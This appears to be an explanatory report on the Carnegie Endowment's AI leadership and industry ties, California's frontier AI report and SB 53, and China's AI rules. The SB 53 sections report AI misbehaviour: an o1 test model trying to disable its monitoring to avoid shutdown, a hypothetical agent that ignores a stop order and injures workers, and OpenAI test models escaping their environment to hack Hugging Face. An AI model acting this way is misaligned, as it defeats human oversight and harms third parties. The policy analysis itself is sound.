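# The Carnegie Endowment's work on artificial intelligence and the people who lead it

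## Carnegie's presidents, program directors and ties to AI companies

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Carnegie) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., whose scholars study international affairs and try to influence how governments conduct them. It dates from 1910 and is separate from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which makes grants. It has nearly 300 researchers around the world, some of them at centers in Beirut, Berlin, Brussels, New Delhi and Singapore.

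Artificial intelligence is a fairly recent subject at Carnegie, which set up its Technology and International Affairs Program (the Technology Program) in 2017 with AI as one of several topics. Some of the program's fellows now write mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### How Carnegie tries to influence policy

*Mission over Model* (Baer, 2026) describes how Carnegie used to put its arguments in front of the people who make rules. Dan Baer, a former US ambassador, was Carnegie's interim president when he wrote the essay. Staff printed reports, dropped them off at Senate office buildings and mailed them to the Pentagon, and a major newspaper might cover the release. Officials read the reports because good overviews of complicated policy problems were scarce.

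Baer thinks that scarcity is over. Many of Carnegie's past publications pulled together other people's work and explained an issue to busy readers, and AI can speed up such writing or sometimes replace it. He suspects that Carnegie may publish less. In his view, the work still worth publishing challenges the prevailing assessment, draws on fieldwork and primary research, or gives readers a framework for a mass of material. He calls these ideas intuitions and says he holds them weakly. Some of Carnegie's outside funders seem to be drawing the opposite conclusion. Baer reports early signs that they will expect AI to make researchers more productive.

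Besides publishing, Carnegie's scholars meet officials and foreign experts in private, including at "track 2" events, where people from countries with diplomatic differences talk without official negotiating roles. Baer attended several with Chinese experts in the two years before his essay. He noticed that once-separate conversations about AI were starting to overlap, though the two sides still disagreed on fundamental questions.

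People also carry ideas into government. When Carnegie announced the Technology Program in March 2017, it said that Denis McDonough, who had been White House chief of staff until that year, would join it as a senior fellow. Jake Sullivan, who had been Vice President Joe Biden's national security adviser, joined a sister program on economics and strategy in the same round of appointments. Former officials like these know which official handles a question and what that official can do about it, and they may return to office themselves.

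Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy. Its press releases and publications carry a notice that the views in them belong to their authors and do not necessarily reflect those of Carnegie, its staff or its trustees. Individual scholars take their own positions on issues such as AI regulation and chip exports to China, and they are free to disagree with one another in print.

### Who decides what

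The Board of Trustees chooses the president, who runs the whole institution. The board's chair, Jane Hartley, a former diplomat, led a committee of trustees in the most recent search. Past presidents have opened offices, started programs and given some subjects more prominence than others.

Below the president, several vice presidents for studies each supervise a group of programs or a region. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Senior Leadership* page, Corey Hinderstein supervises the Technology Program, the Nuclear Policy Program and a program on sustainability, climate and geopolitics. Having one person oversee work on both AI and nuclear weapons is convenient for research on how AI affects nuclear deterrence. Evan Feigenbaum oversees work on East and South Asia, so either he or Hinderstein could oversee work on China's AI policy.

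Program directors manage the research. The Carnegie staff profile *Arthur Nelson* lists the duties of one of the Technology Program's two co-directors as developing research, setting strategy, running operations and engaging with policymakers. Fellows do the research and publish it under their own names. Carnegie has no house view, so the conclusions are the fellows' own, but directors and vice presidents still have considerable influence over which questions get staff and money.

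### The presidents and their record on AI

William J. Burns became Carnegie's ninth president on 4 February 2015. He had spent 33 years as a diplomat, serving as ambassador to Russia and finally as deputy secretary of state. In 2013 he led the back-channel talks with Iran that helped produce an initial nuclear agreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *William J. Burns Named Next Carnegie President* (2014) noted that several earlier presidents had also held high office. The first president, Elihu Root, served as secretary of war and then secretary of state.

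AI became part of Carnegie's formal program of work under Burns. On 27 March 2017 the Carnegie Endowment (2017) announced the Technology Program, which was intended to narrow the gap between the pace of innovation and the rules and strategies that govern it. Its remit included AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Burns later called the program one of Carnegie's most important new initiatives. But his remarks in the program's two founding announcements do not mention AI, and as president he seems to have backed the new field and left its content to others.

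Burns left to run the Central Intelligence Agency and was sworn in as its director on 19 March 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *William Burns*. Thomas Carothers, a scholar of democracy who already directed Carnegie's program on democracy, conflict and governance, became interim president. The Budapest Forum's *Thomas Carothers*, a speaker's biography from that period, describes him as overseeing all of Carnegie's research programs and does not connect him with AI.

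Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar became Carnegie's tenth president on 1 November 2021. Carnegie gave that date when it announced his appointment in September (Carnegie Endowment 2021), though some accounts give 2022. The 2021 date also fits the "nearly five years" Carnegie credited him with when he announced his departure. Cuéllar was born in Matamoros, Mexico, moved to California at fourteen, and had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California since 2015. Before that he taught at Stanford for more than two decades, directed its institute for international studies and worked in the Obama White House.

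Of the three most recent permanent presidents, Cuéllar has by far the longest record on AI. He had written on law and AI before joining Carnegie, and he began organizing classes on AI at Stanford nearly a decade ago. One of his first plans was to reopen a West Coast office in Silicon Valley, and Carnegie California opened in Palo Alto. In its 15 January statement on his coming departure, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) listed AI expertise among the things it had built under him. In 2024 he joined the working group that wrote California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy, which he co-led with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. He also co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation, a separate subject, though some leaders of the AI industry have looked to nuclear arms control for ideas on managing their technology.

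Cuéllar stepped down in July 2026, and Baer served as interim president until the autumn. *Mission over Model*, which appeared on 5 August, is more about AI's effect on Carnegie's own work than about AI policy. It goes further on that narrower question than the founding announcements under Burns or Haines's statement on her appointment.

Avril Haines took office as Carnegie's eleventh president on 28 September 2026. She was the US Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025, and had earlier been deputy director of the CIA and principal deputy national security adviser. She is a lawyer with an undergraduate degree in physics. She came to Carnegie from Oxford, where she was studying the ethical culture of decision-making in national security, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Our President* page.

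Her public record on AI is thin. While she was still in government, she warned that Russia was deploying AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine (Defense One, 2026). When the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced her appointment on 11 June, her statement began with "rapid technological change" but did not name AI. In November she gave the keynote at the launch of a national security law initiative at Harvard Law School. Neither the headline of Harvard Law Today's article, *Avril Haines calls for rethinking the international order* (2026), nor the summary beneath it mentions AI.

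In early December Haines was in New Delhi for the Global Technology Summit, where the published emphasis was again on geopolitics. Hindustan Times' *‘India and US must shape new global order’* (2026), an article on her visit, begins with a list of short-term challenges from Beijing: expanding surveillance, aggressive cyber operations and support for Russia's war in Ukraine. She had then been president for about ten weeks, too short a time to judge what she will do with the AI work she inherited.

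### The Technology Program's directors and fellows

George Perkovich, then a vice president for studies, led the Technology Program when it began. Katherine (Kate) Charlet became its first director on 17 July 2017. She had spent the previous decade at the Department of Defense and the White House, most recently as acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative was already the core of the program. Her job, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017), was to continue that initiative and launch new ones on AI and biotechnology.

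Michael Nelson directed the program between Charlet and Marjory Blumenthal, though some accounts omit him. He had previously opened the Washington policy office of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and before that worked on technology policy at Microsoft, according to sparks & honey's *Michael Nelson*. The dates of his term are uncertain, but a copy of his professional profile on Icebreaker lists his move from director to senior fellow in June 2021, which would fit with Blumenthal's arrival that year.

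Blumenthal directed the program from 2021 to 2022, according to the dates in the National Academy of Public Administration's *Marjory Blumenthal*. She had previously been executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and then a researcher at RAND, a policy research organization. Her work there included the safety of automated vehicles and the opportunities and problems of AI, as the OECD's *Marjory Blumenthal* notes. She had more direct experience of AI policy than Charlet, whose background was in cyber defense.

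The program's current co-directors are Jon Bateman, who is also a senior fellow, and Arthur Nelson. The Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* page lists three areas of AI research. The first is geopolitics and international security, where the stated aim is to reduce the dangers of a race toward advanced AI. The second is how low- and middle-income economies can adapt to AI. The third is governance, by which the program means building institutions fit for AI at every level from the state to the international.

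The names on the program's staff list in September 2026, part of the Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program*, suggest that geopolitics gets the most attention:

| Scholar | Position | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Winter-Levy | Senior fellow | Emerging technology and national security, especially the geopolitics of AI |
| Scott Singer | Fellow; co-director, China AI Initiative | China's AI ecosystem, US-China dialogue on AI, comparative approaches to AI safety |
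| Anton Leicht | Fellow | The political economy of AI |
| Teddy Tawil | Visiting researcher | The economics and geopolitics of AI |
| Jane Munga | Fellow, Africa Program | Technology policy in Africa |
| Alicia Wanless | Senior fellow | The information environment |

Carnegie's China AI Initiative studies Chinese AI policy using Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. Carnegie's nonresident scholars include the philosopher Seth Lazar and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who specialized in AI and national security, has left Carnegie. He had joined from the Commerce Department, where he advised Secretary Gina Raimondo on AI, semiconductors and export controls between 2023 and 2025. His Carnegie profile lists no new employer.

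Matt Sheehan, one of Carnegie's best-known writers on Chinese AI, is not on the list, although readers often assume he is in this program. He is probably now in the Asia Program, under which Carnegie published an article of his in November 2026.

### Independence from industry and government

Staff of Carnegie's Technology Program write that the institution's more than 100 years of independence insulate it from "the industry and government capture that constrain many other voices." Capture means that a body which should judge an industry or a government comes to serve its interests instead, through money, career prospects or familiarity. Carnegie's age is weak evidence against any of these influences. An old institution may have a reputation to protect and savings to fall back on, but its staff still have careers and its projects still have funders.

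Cuéllar joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, on 21 January 2026, six days after Carnegie announced that he would leave in July. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the Trust exists to hold it to that purpose. The Trust selects members of Anthropic's board and advises the board and management on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. For about six months, Carnegie's president also helped to oversee one of the companies whose conduct the think tank's AI scholars had reason to examine.

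Safeguards on Anthropic's side included that trustees have no financial stake in the company and that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it (Anthropic, 2026). Cuéllar therefore could not profit from a rise in Anthropic's value, and his task as a trustee was to serve the public purpose even where it conflicted with the company's commercial interest. One can reasonably see this as public service of the same kind as his work for California.

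The rule on financial stakes covers only one kind of influence, though. In the statement that accompanied his appointment, Cuéllar credited Anthropic's leadership with "a genuine commitment" to thinking about the effects of its work on society. Anthropic cited his presidency of Carnegie among his qualifications. Its announcement does not mention any arrangement for him to step back from Carnegie's AI research while he held both posts, and Carnegie's statement of 15 January does not mention the Trust.

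Cuéllar had planned to return to Stanford to lead the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and a graduate scholarship program. He started at the center in July, as Social Science Space reported. On 4 August, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments worldwide. He gave up his seat on the Trust to take the job. Dastin reports in the Reuters article *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Cuéllar answers to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and that the Trust has four members.

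Cuéllar's resignation from the Trust removed the plainest conflict of interest, since nobody should help choose a company's board while working for its management. It did not resolve possible conflicts in the months before. A trustee or think tank head who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Nothing in the public record indicates that Cuéllar was discussing a job while he ran Carnegie, or that he softened any Carnegie publication. But outsiders have no good way to check, and the short interval between the posts gives them a reason to ask.

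Anthropic had practical reasons to want Cuéllar. The Pentagon had blacklisted its technology earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses, and the Trump administration had temporarily barred it from selling its most advanced models to foreigners. In the August announcement, Anthropic quoted Cuéllar as saying that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, and that no place mattered more for shaping that work than Anthropic. In Dastin's report, Oren Cass, a friend of Cuéllar's who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, said he expected Cuéllar to be open-minded toward the administration. Cass was assessing him as a negotiator and did not address what the move meant for Carnegie.

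California's report came out in June 2025, seven months before Cuéllar joined the Trust, so he had no post at Anthropic when he co-led the report and helped write it. The report later informed SB 53, the state's law on large frontier AI developers, which Anthropic endorsed. A critic could read the endorsement as a sign that Cuéllar and his future employer shared an outlook, but it is equally consistent with a company that favored some regulation and later hired someone who had thought about it.

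Carnegie's rule against institutional positions gives its scholars some protection in a case like this. A president with ties to a company has no official position on AI to shift in the company's favor, and a vice president and two co-directors stand between the president and the fellows. But a president can still affect which programs grow. Fellows may also hesitate to criticize a company that their president helps to oversee, and readers couldn't detect that hesitation from what the fellows publish.

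Any financial ties to AI companies are harder to assess. Baer's essay confirms that outside funders pay for some of Carnegie's research and have views on how researchers should work. The Technology Program does not name the donors behind its AI research in its description of itself, so readers lack the information they would most need to test the claim that it is insulated from industry.

More people move between Carnegie and government than between Carnegie and industry. Burns went from Carnegie to the CIA, and Haines came to Carnegie after running the intelligence agencies. The Technology Program's visiting scholars include Alejandro Mayorkas, a former secretary of homeland security. Haines presents such experience as an advantage, saying she has seen from the inside both the power and the limits of what governments can do alone. It probably does help an organization that wants officials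 to listen. But many of the people assessing American AI policy at Carnegie have helped make American policy, and they may share assumptions with their successors that an outsider would question.

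## California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier AI safety. According to Lawfare, the bill would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Newsom shared the aim of preventing catastrophes, but he thought the bill would put a blanket restriction on the use of frontier AI and did not suit such a fast-changing technology.

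That same month he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, to write a report that could guide later laws. Their working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final text on 17 June.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 authors, four of whom, including Cuéllar, had a Carnegie affiliation. Scott Singer led the writing with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. Ian Klaus, the founding director of Carnegie California, belonged to the writing and editing group, and Jonathan Zittrain was a senior advisor. The four acted in their own capacity and not for Carnegie, though Carnegie lists the report among its research.

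The March draft already contained the main proposals, and the clearest addition to the final text is newer evidence. In April, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a need for them. The final text states that evidence of weapons risks and of loss of control had grown since March.

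### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the early internet

Governments that regulate AI early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless rules, but if they wait, the harm may already have happened. An international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called this the "evidence dilemma". Bommasani and colleagues looked for ways to resolve it in the history of other industries, focusing on moments when a rule could have changed the outcome.

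The report uses tobacco as an example of what happens when a company knows more than its customers and regulators. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the link. In public, the companies stressed uncertainty and funded organizations that called for more studies. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each pack. Much of the evidence came out through lawsuits, and the 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The authors conclude that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that someone independent should check it, since a company can also distort evidence that is already public.

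The oil industry knew about the harm of climate change before most of it had happened. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute connected rising carbon dioxide with melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues infer that models and simulations can justify action before anyone observes the damage. They would apply the same reasoning to laboratory tests of AI. In one such test, OpenAI's o1 model was given information suggesting that it was being monitored and would be shut down, and it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of runs.

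The internet's first engineers designed it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day, and Morris could not stop it. The courts convicted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained in the network on which the commercial internet grew. The report concludes that early design choices are hard to undo, and that when a technology has no rules of its own, courts end up regulating it after the damage is done.

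These comparisons make a good case for disclosure but a weaker one for any particular rule. The report says it is not attributing the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers, but it uses cases in which the early warnings were right. It also gives three brief examples of regulation that worked (pesticides, building codes and seat belts). In none of the six cases did governments act early against a danger that turned out to be small, so the comparisons are unlikely to persuade a reader who suspects that AI is such a danger. The report's proposals are more cautious than its historical comparisons, since most of them are ways to gather evidence.

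### How the report became SB 53

The report neither supports nor opposes any bill. Within weeks of its release, on 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. The provisions he added drew on the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also describes the law as building on the report. Both politicians had an interest in crediting the experts, but the claim is believable because the provisions closely resemble the report's proposals.

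The main figures in the law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, are these:

| Item | Rule in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | Training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Large frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates |
| Catastrophic risk | A model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
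| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

**Transparency.** Outsiders know too little about how companies build and test their models. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored major developers on openness. The developers averaged 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on how they reduce risks, and 15 percent on their models' effects after release. The report asks for disclosure in all three areas, as well as on security and pre-release testing.

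SB 53 adopted the parts of the report about safety. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and secures its models, and it must follow that framework. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law does not require data on how people use the models, the area where developers were least open, according to the index. A separate California law already covered training data.

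The report favors third-party assessors with no commercial ties to the developer, because developers may miss dangers in their own products or have reasons to play them down. According to the report, many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so an outsider who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. It proposes a "safe harbor", a legal protection for research in the public interest like the one cybersecurity testers have. It also calls for a way to share findings with every company affected, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

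Less of this proposal became law than of any other. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors but does not require them to use any, and it contains no safe harbor.

**Whistleblower protection.** Employees sometimes know about dangers that their company has not disclosed. Many laws protect them only when they report illegal conduct, and a company can break its own safety policy without breaking the law. The report suggests that lawmakers consider protecting people who raise a wider range of concerns in good faith, and discusses whether to include contractors.

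SB 53 closes part of this gap by making a large developer's framework binding, so that employees can report a failure to follow it as a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on older, more general laws. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

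**Reporting harmful events.** Testing AI systems before release will never catch every problem. Aviation and medicine have systems that collect reports of accidents, malfunctions and near misses so that regulators can spot patterns. To build a similar system for AI, a government has to decide which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and who can see it.

SB 53 has California's Office of Emergency Services receive reports, including from members of the public. Its short list of reportable events leaves out most near misses. The list includes loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), if either causes death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to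 provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The report calls thresholds an imperfect but necessary way to identify the frontier developers a rule covers. It gives computing power and number of users as examples, and recommends that governments be able to change the measure as well as the cutoff. SB 53 uses computing power and revenue. Revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is, but using it spares small companies the heavier duties. The computing threshold may become outdated. The report notes that developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of performance, so a future model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

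Updating the thresholds is also slow. FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general revise the definitions. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the Legislature change them.

### If-then commitments

Carnegie had published a related idea in September 2024, the month of the veto. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar there, proposed that developers decide in advance what they would do if a model reached a dangerous capability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent users from easily getting such help, and would delay the model if the safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and later joined the company.

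This approach lets people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive agree on what to do when it does. Developers also avoid adopting safeguards they may never need. The weak point is the test for the capability that triggers a safeguard, because a developer that fails to detect the capability will not apply the safeguard.

Several companies had already published frameworks of this kind by the time of the California report, which said that only time would show whether the companies would follow them. SB 53 makes such commitments legally binding without dictating their content. A large developer must set out thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it chooses the thresholds itself. This gives developers an incentive to promise less, so that they have fewer commitments they could break.

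### An incident under the law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A chemical plant uses the model as an agent to adjust its equipment. On 1 March the agent does not stop when instructed, a tank overflows, and two workers are burned. The company learns of this the same day.

The company is a large frontier developer because its model is above the computing threshold and its revenue is above the revenue threshold. Loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident, so the company has until 16 March to give the Office of Emergency Services a brief description of the incident and say when it happened, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the same agent is still running at other plants and someone could die, the company has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police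 or a public safety agency.

The office reviews the report and may pass it to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain it through a records request. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies. A safety employee who believes the company ignored its own framework can go to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

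If the company reports late or has broken its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.05 percent of this company's revenue, so bad publicity might well worry it more. SB 53 does not let the state order the model offline, and the workers would need to seek compensation under ordinary liability law. If the agent had instead broken into another company's computers and copied files without hurting anyone, there might have been no duty to report.

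### Objections from both directions

Technology companies fought both bills, though Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened over SB 1047, a move Pho (2026) calls unusual in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that OpenAI opposed SB 53 and that lobbying weakened the bill before it passed.

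Critics of such laws usually complain that each state will write different rules, that disclosure will expose trade secrets, and that paperwork will slow innovation. Bommasani and colleagues answer that states should align their rules, that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, and that they can give the sensitive parts to the government alone. They also "strongly believe" that the industry is so immature that it could become more open with little or no harm to its other goals. This last claim is a judgment they don't support with measurements, but the duties that ended up in SB 53 are light enough to make it plausible.

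The report's view of differences between states has held up fairly well. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Complying with three similar laws is still harder for a company than complying with one.

Critics who wanted stronger rules have the better argument. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, so the state has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The California report's motto was "trust but verify", and its tobacco and oil cases were meant to show that disclosure fails without independent checks. SB 53 still relies much more on trusting companies'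 disclosures than on verifying them.

Carnegie replies that the law was a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by 13 authors with Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to generate the evidence that later policies will need. It concedes that California has to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, one of the authors, contributed before he went to work for Anthropic, which the law regulates.

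### SB 53 in 2026

The law's first hard case came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pho, the state held that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it. Wiener said that Newsom should have kept the original bill.

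The California report had pointed to this kind of danger. It called oversight of internal testing critical and compared it with biosecurity rules, which govern research inside a laboratory whether or not anything is released. SB 53 addressed this only in part, through the summaries of internal risks.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI lab to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. This definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, but not an agent that damaged its developer's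 own systems.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of breaking the existing law, SB 53. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that, according to the group, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but failed to do so for its latest models. SB 53 was designed for this sort of claim, because it concerns a company's own promises. No penalty under the law seems to have become public by early December.

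California sued OpenAI in November under older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that it violated its own internal policies. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The unfair competition law covers business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still support the case, but the main claims do not need it. California is asking a court to deal with a danger that its AI law did not cover, which the report warned of in its account of the Morris case.

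Newsom has meanwhile taken up some of the ideas he vetoed. In September he signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry and standards for AI auditors. He also ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the kill switch, Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing during training and after release, and wider incident reporting. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

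These are still recommendations. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* reports that the governor wants agencies to start preparing before the Legislature passes the bills. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign them.

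## How Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer explain China's AI rules

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer direct Carnegie's China AI Initiative. Sheehan, a senior fellow in the Asia Program, worked in China from 2010 to 2016, including as a news correspondent. He reads, writes and speaks Mandarin, according to Carnegie's *Matt Sheehan* page. Singer, who led the writing of the California report, specializes in AI safety and brings American and Chinese experts together for track 2 talks. Carnegie's *China AI Initiative* page lists eight other people on the team, several of whom study Chinese AI full time.

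Sheehan calls his method "reverse engineering". He starts with the final text of a regulation, breaks it into terms and requirements, and searches state newspapers, academic papers, company reports and earlier rules for the first appearance of each. He also interviews people who advised the drafters. Unusual phrases are the easiest to trace. "Algorithmic recommendation", for example, was rare in state media until late 2016, when articles criticizing one popular news app began to use it.

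### The policy funnel

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The funnel starts with events in society, such as a new technology or a scandal, that officials feel they must deal with. Economic and political conditions limit their options. Communist Party ideology and the priorities of President Xi Jinping then shape how officials understand the problem. For instance, Xi said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and left the details to others.

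In the third layer, the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over remedies. In the last layer, ministries and party bodies write the rule. Proposals often move back and forth between layers, but Sheehan thinks most of the work on AI rules has happened in the last two. This is the contentious part of his account, because many foreign observers assume that Xi makes every decision that matters.

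The lead agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator whose main job is to control online content. It knows much more about censorship than about machine learning, so it relies on outside experts. More than 100 may advise on a single regulation, and some draft passages. One CAC bureau writes the text and circulates it to the other bureaus, then to other ministries. The CAC publishes a draft for comment, revises it and consults the ministries again. Some ministries usually co-sign the final version.

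### Recommendation algorithms

China's first binding AI regulation grew out of a dispute over a news app. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Jinri Toutiao in 2012. The app used an algorithm to pick each user's stories, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values.

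Sheehan (2024) explains in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but now a machine was choosing the stories. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, answered that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018, the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologized.

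The regulation took effect in March 2022. Companies must spread "positive energy" and have staff adjust lists of trending topics to suit official values. Users can turn off recommendations, delete the tags used to personalize them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights. Companies may not use algorithms for unreasonable price discrimination.

One clause of the regulation, which has no obvious connection with censorship, tells companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* had reported that delivery apps set such short delivery times that drivers ran red lights, and that some died. The article, which drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists, caused a public outcry. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the article was the reason for the clause.

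This is the best evidence for the funnel, because the people involved confirmed what the sequence of events suggested. It also shows how little room there is for outside influence, since police often detained the leaders of delivery workers' strikes while officials were writing protections for those workers.

### Synthetic media and the algorithm registry

In February 2019 an internet user called Face Change Bro put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from an old television series, and the clip went viral. Chinese officials, like their American counterparts, were worried about deepfakes, and within months the legislature had banned the use of technology to fake a person's likeness.

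Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, had commercial plans for AI-generated media. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific term and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the new term in its next regulation, along with a much broader definition that covers text, images, audio and video. The change may therefore have given Tencent a milder term but also a broader rule. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent pushed officials to adopt the term or they picked it up on their own.

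The deep synthesis regulation took effect in January 2023. Providers must put a digital watermark in everything they generate and add a conspicuous label if the content could mislead the public. They must remind users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice, and they may not produce fake news.

Both regulations require companies to file with the algorithm registry, a CAC database of algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The public can see each algorithm's type, where the company uses it and, in simple terms, how it works. Sheehan worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that the CAC also collects lists of training datasets, details of any biometric or identity data, and the company's assessment of the algorithm's security. Some companies had to make more than five filings for one app.

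The idea may have come from Liu Deliang, a law professor who called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. It may also owe something to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which one expert pointed to during the CAC's consultations. China's registry covers companies but not the state. Sheehan sees this as typical of Chinese data rules, which give citizens real protection from companies but none from the government.

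### The generative AI rules, April to July 2023

Regulators signed the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules technically covered chatbots, but their labeling requirement was more useful for fake videos than for chatbot answers, so the CAC wrote new rules. It published a draft on 11 April 2023 and the final text in July.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
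|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Providers must take effective measures to increase these qualities |
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable, depending on the type of service |
| Security assessment | Developers must assess their systems and submit the results to regulators | Applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
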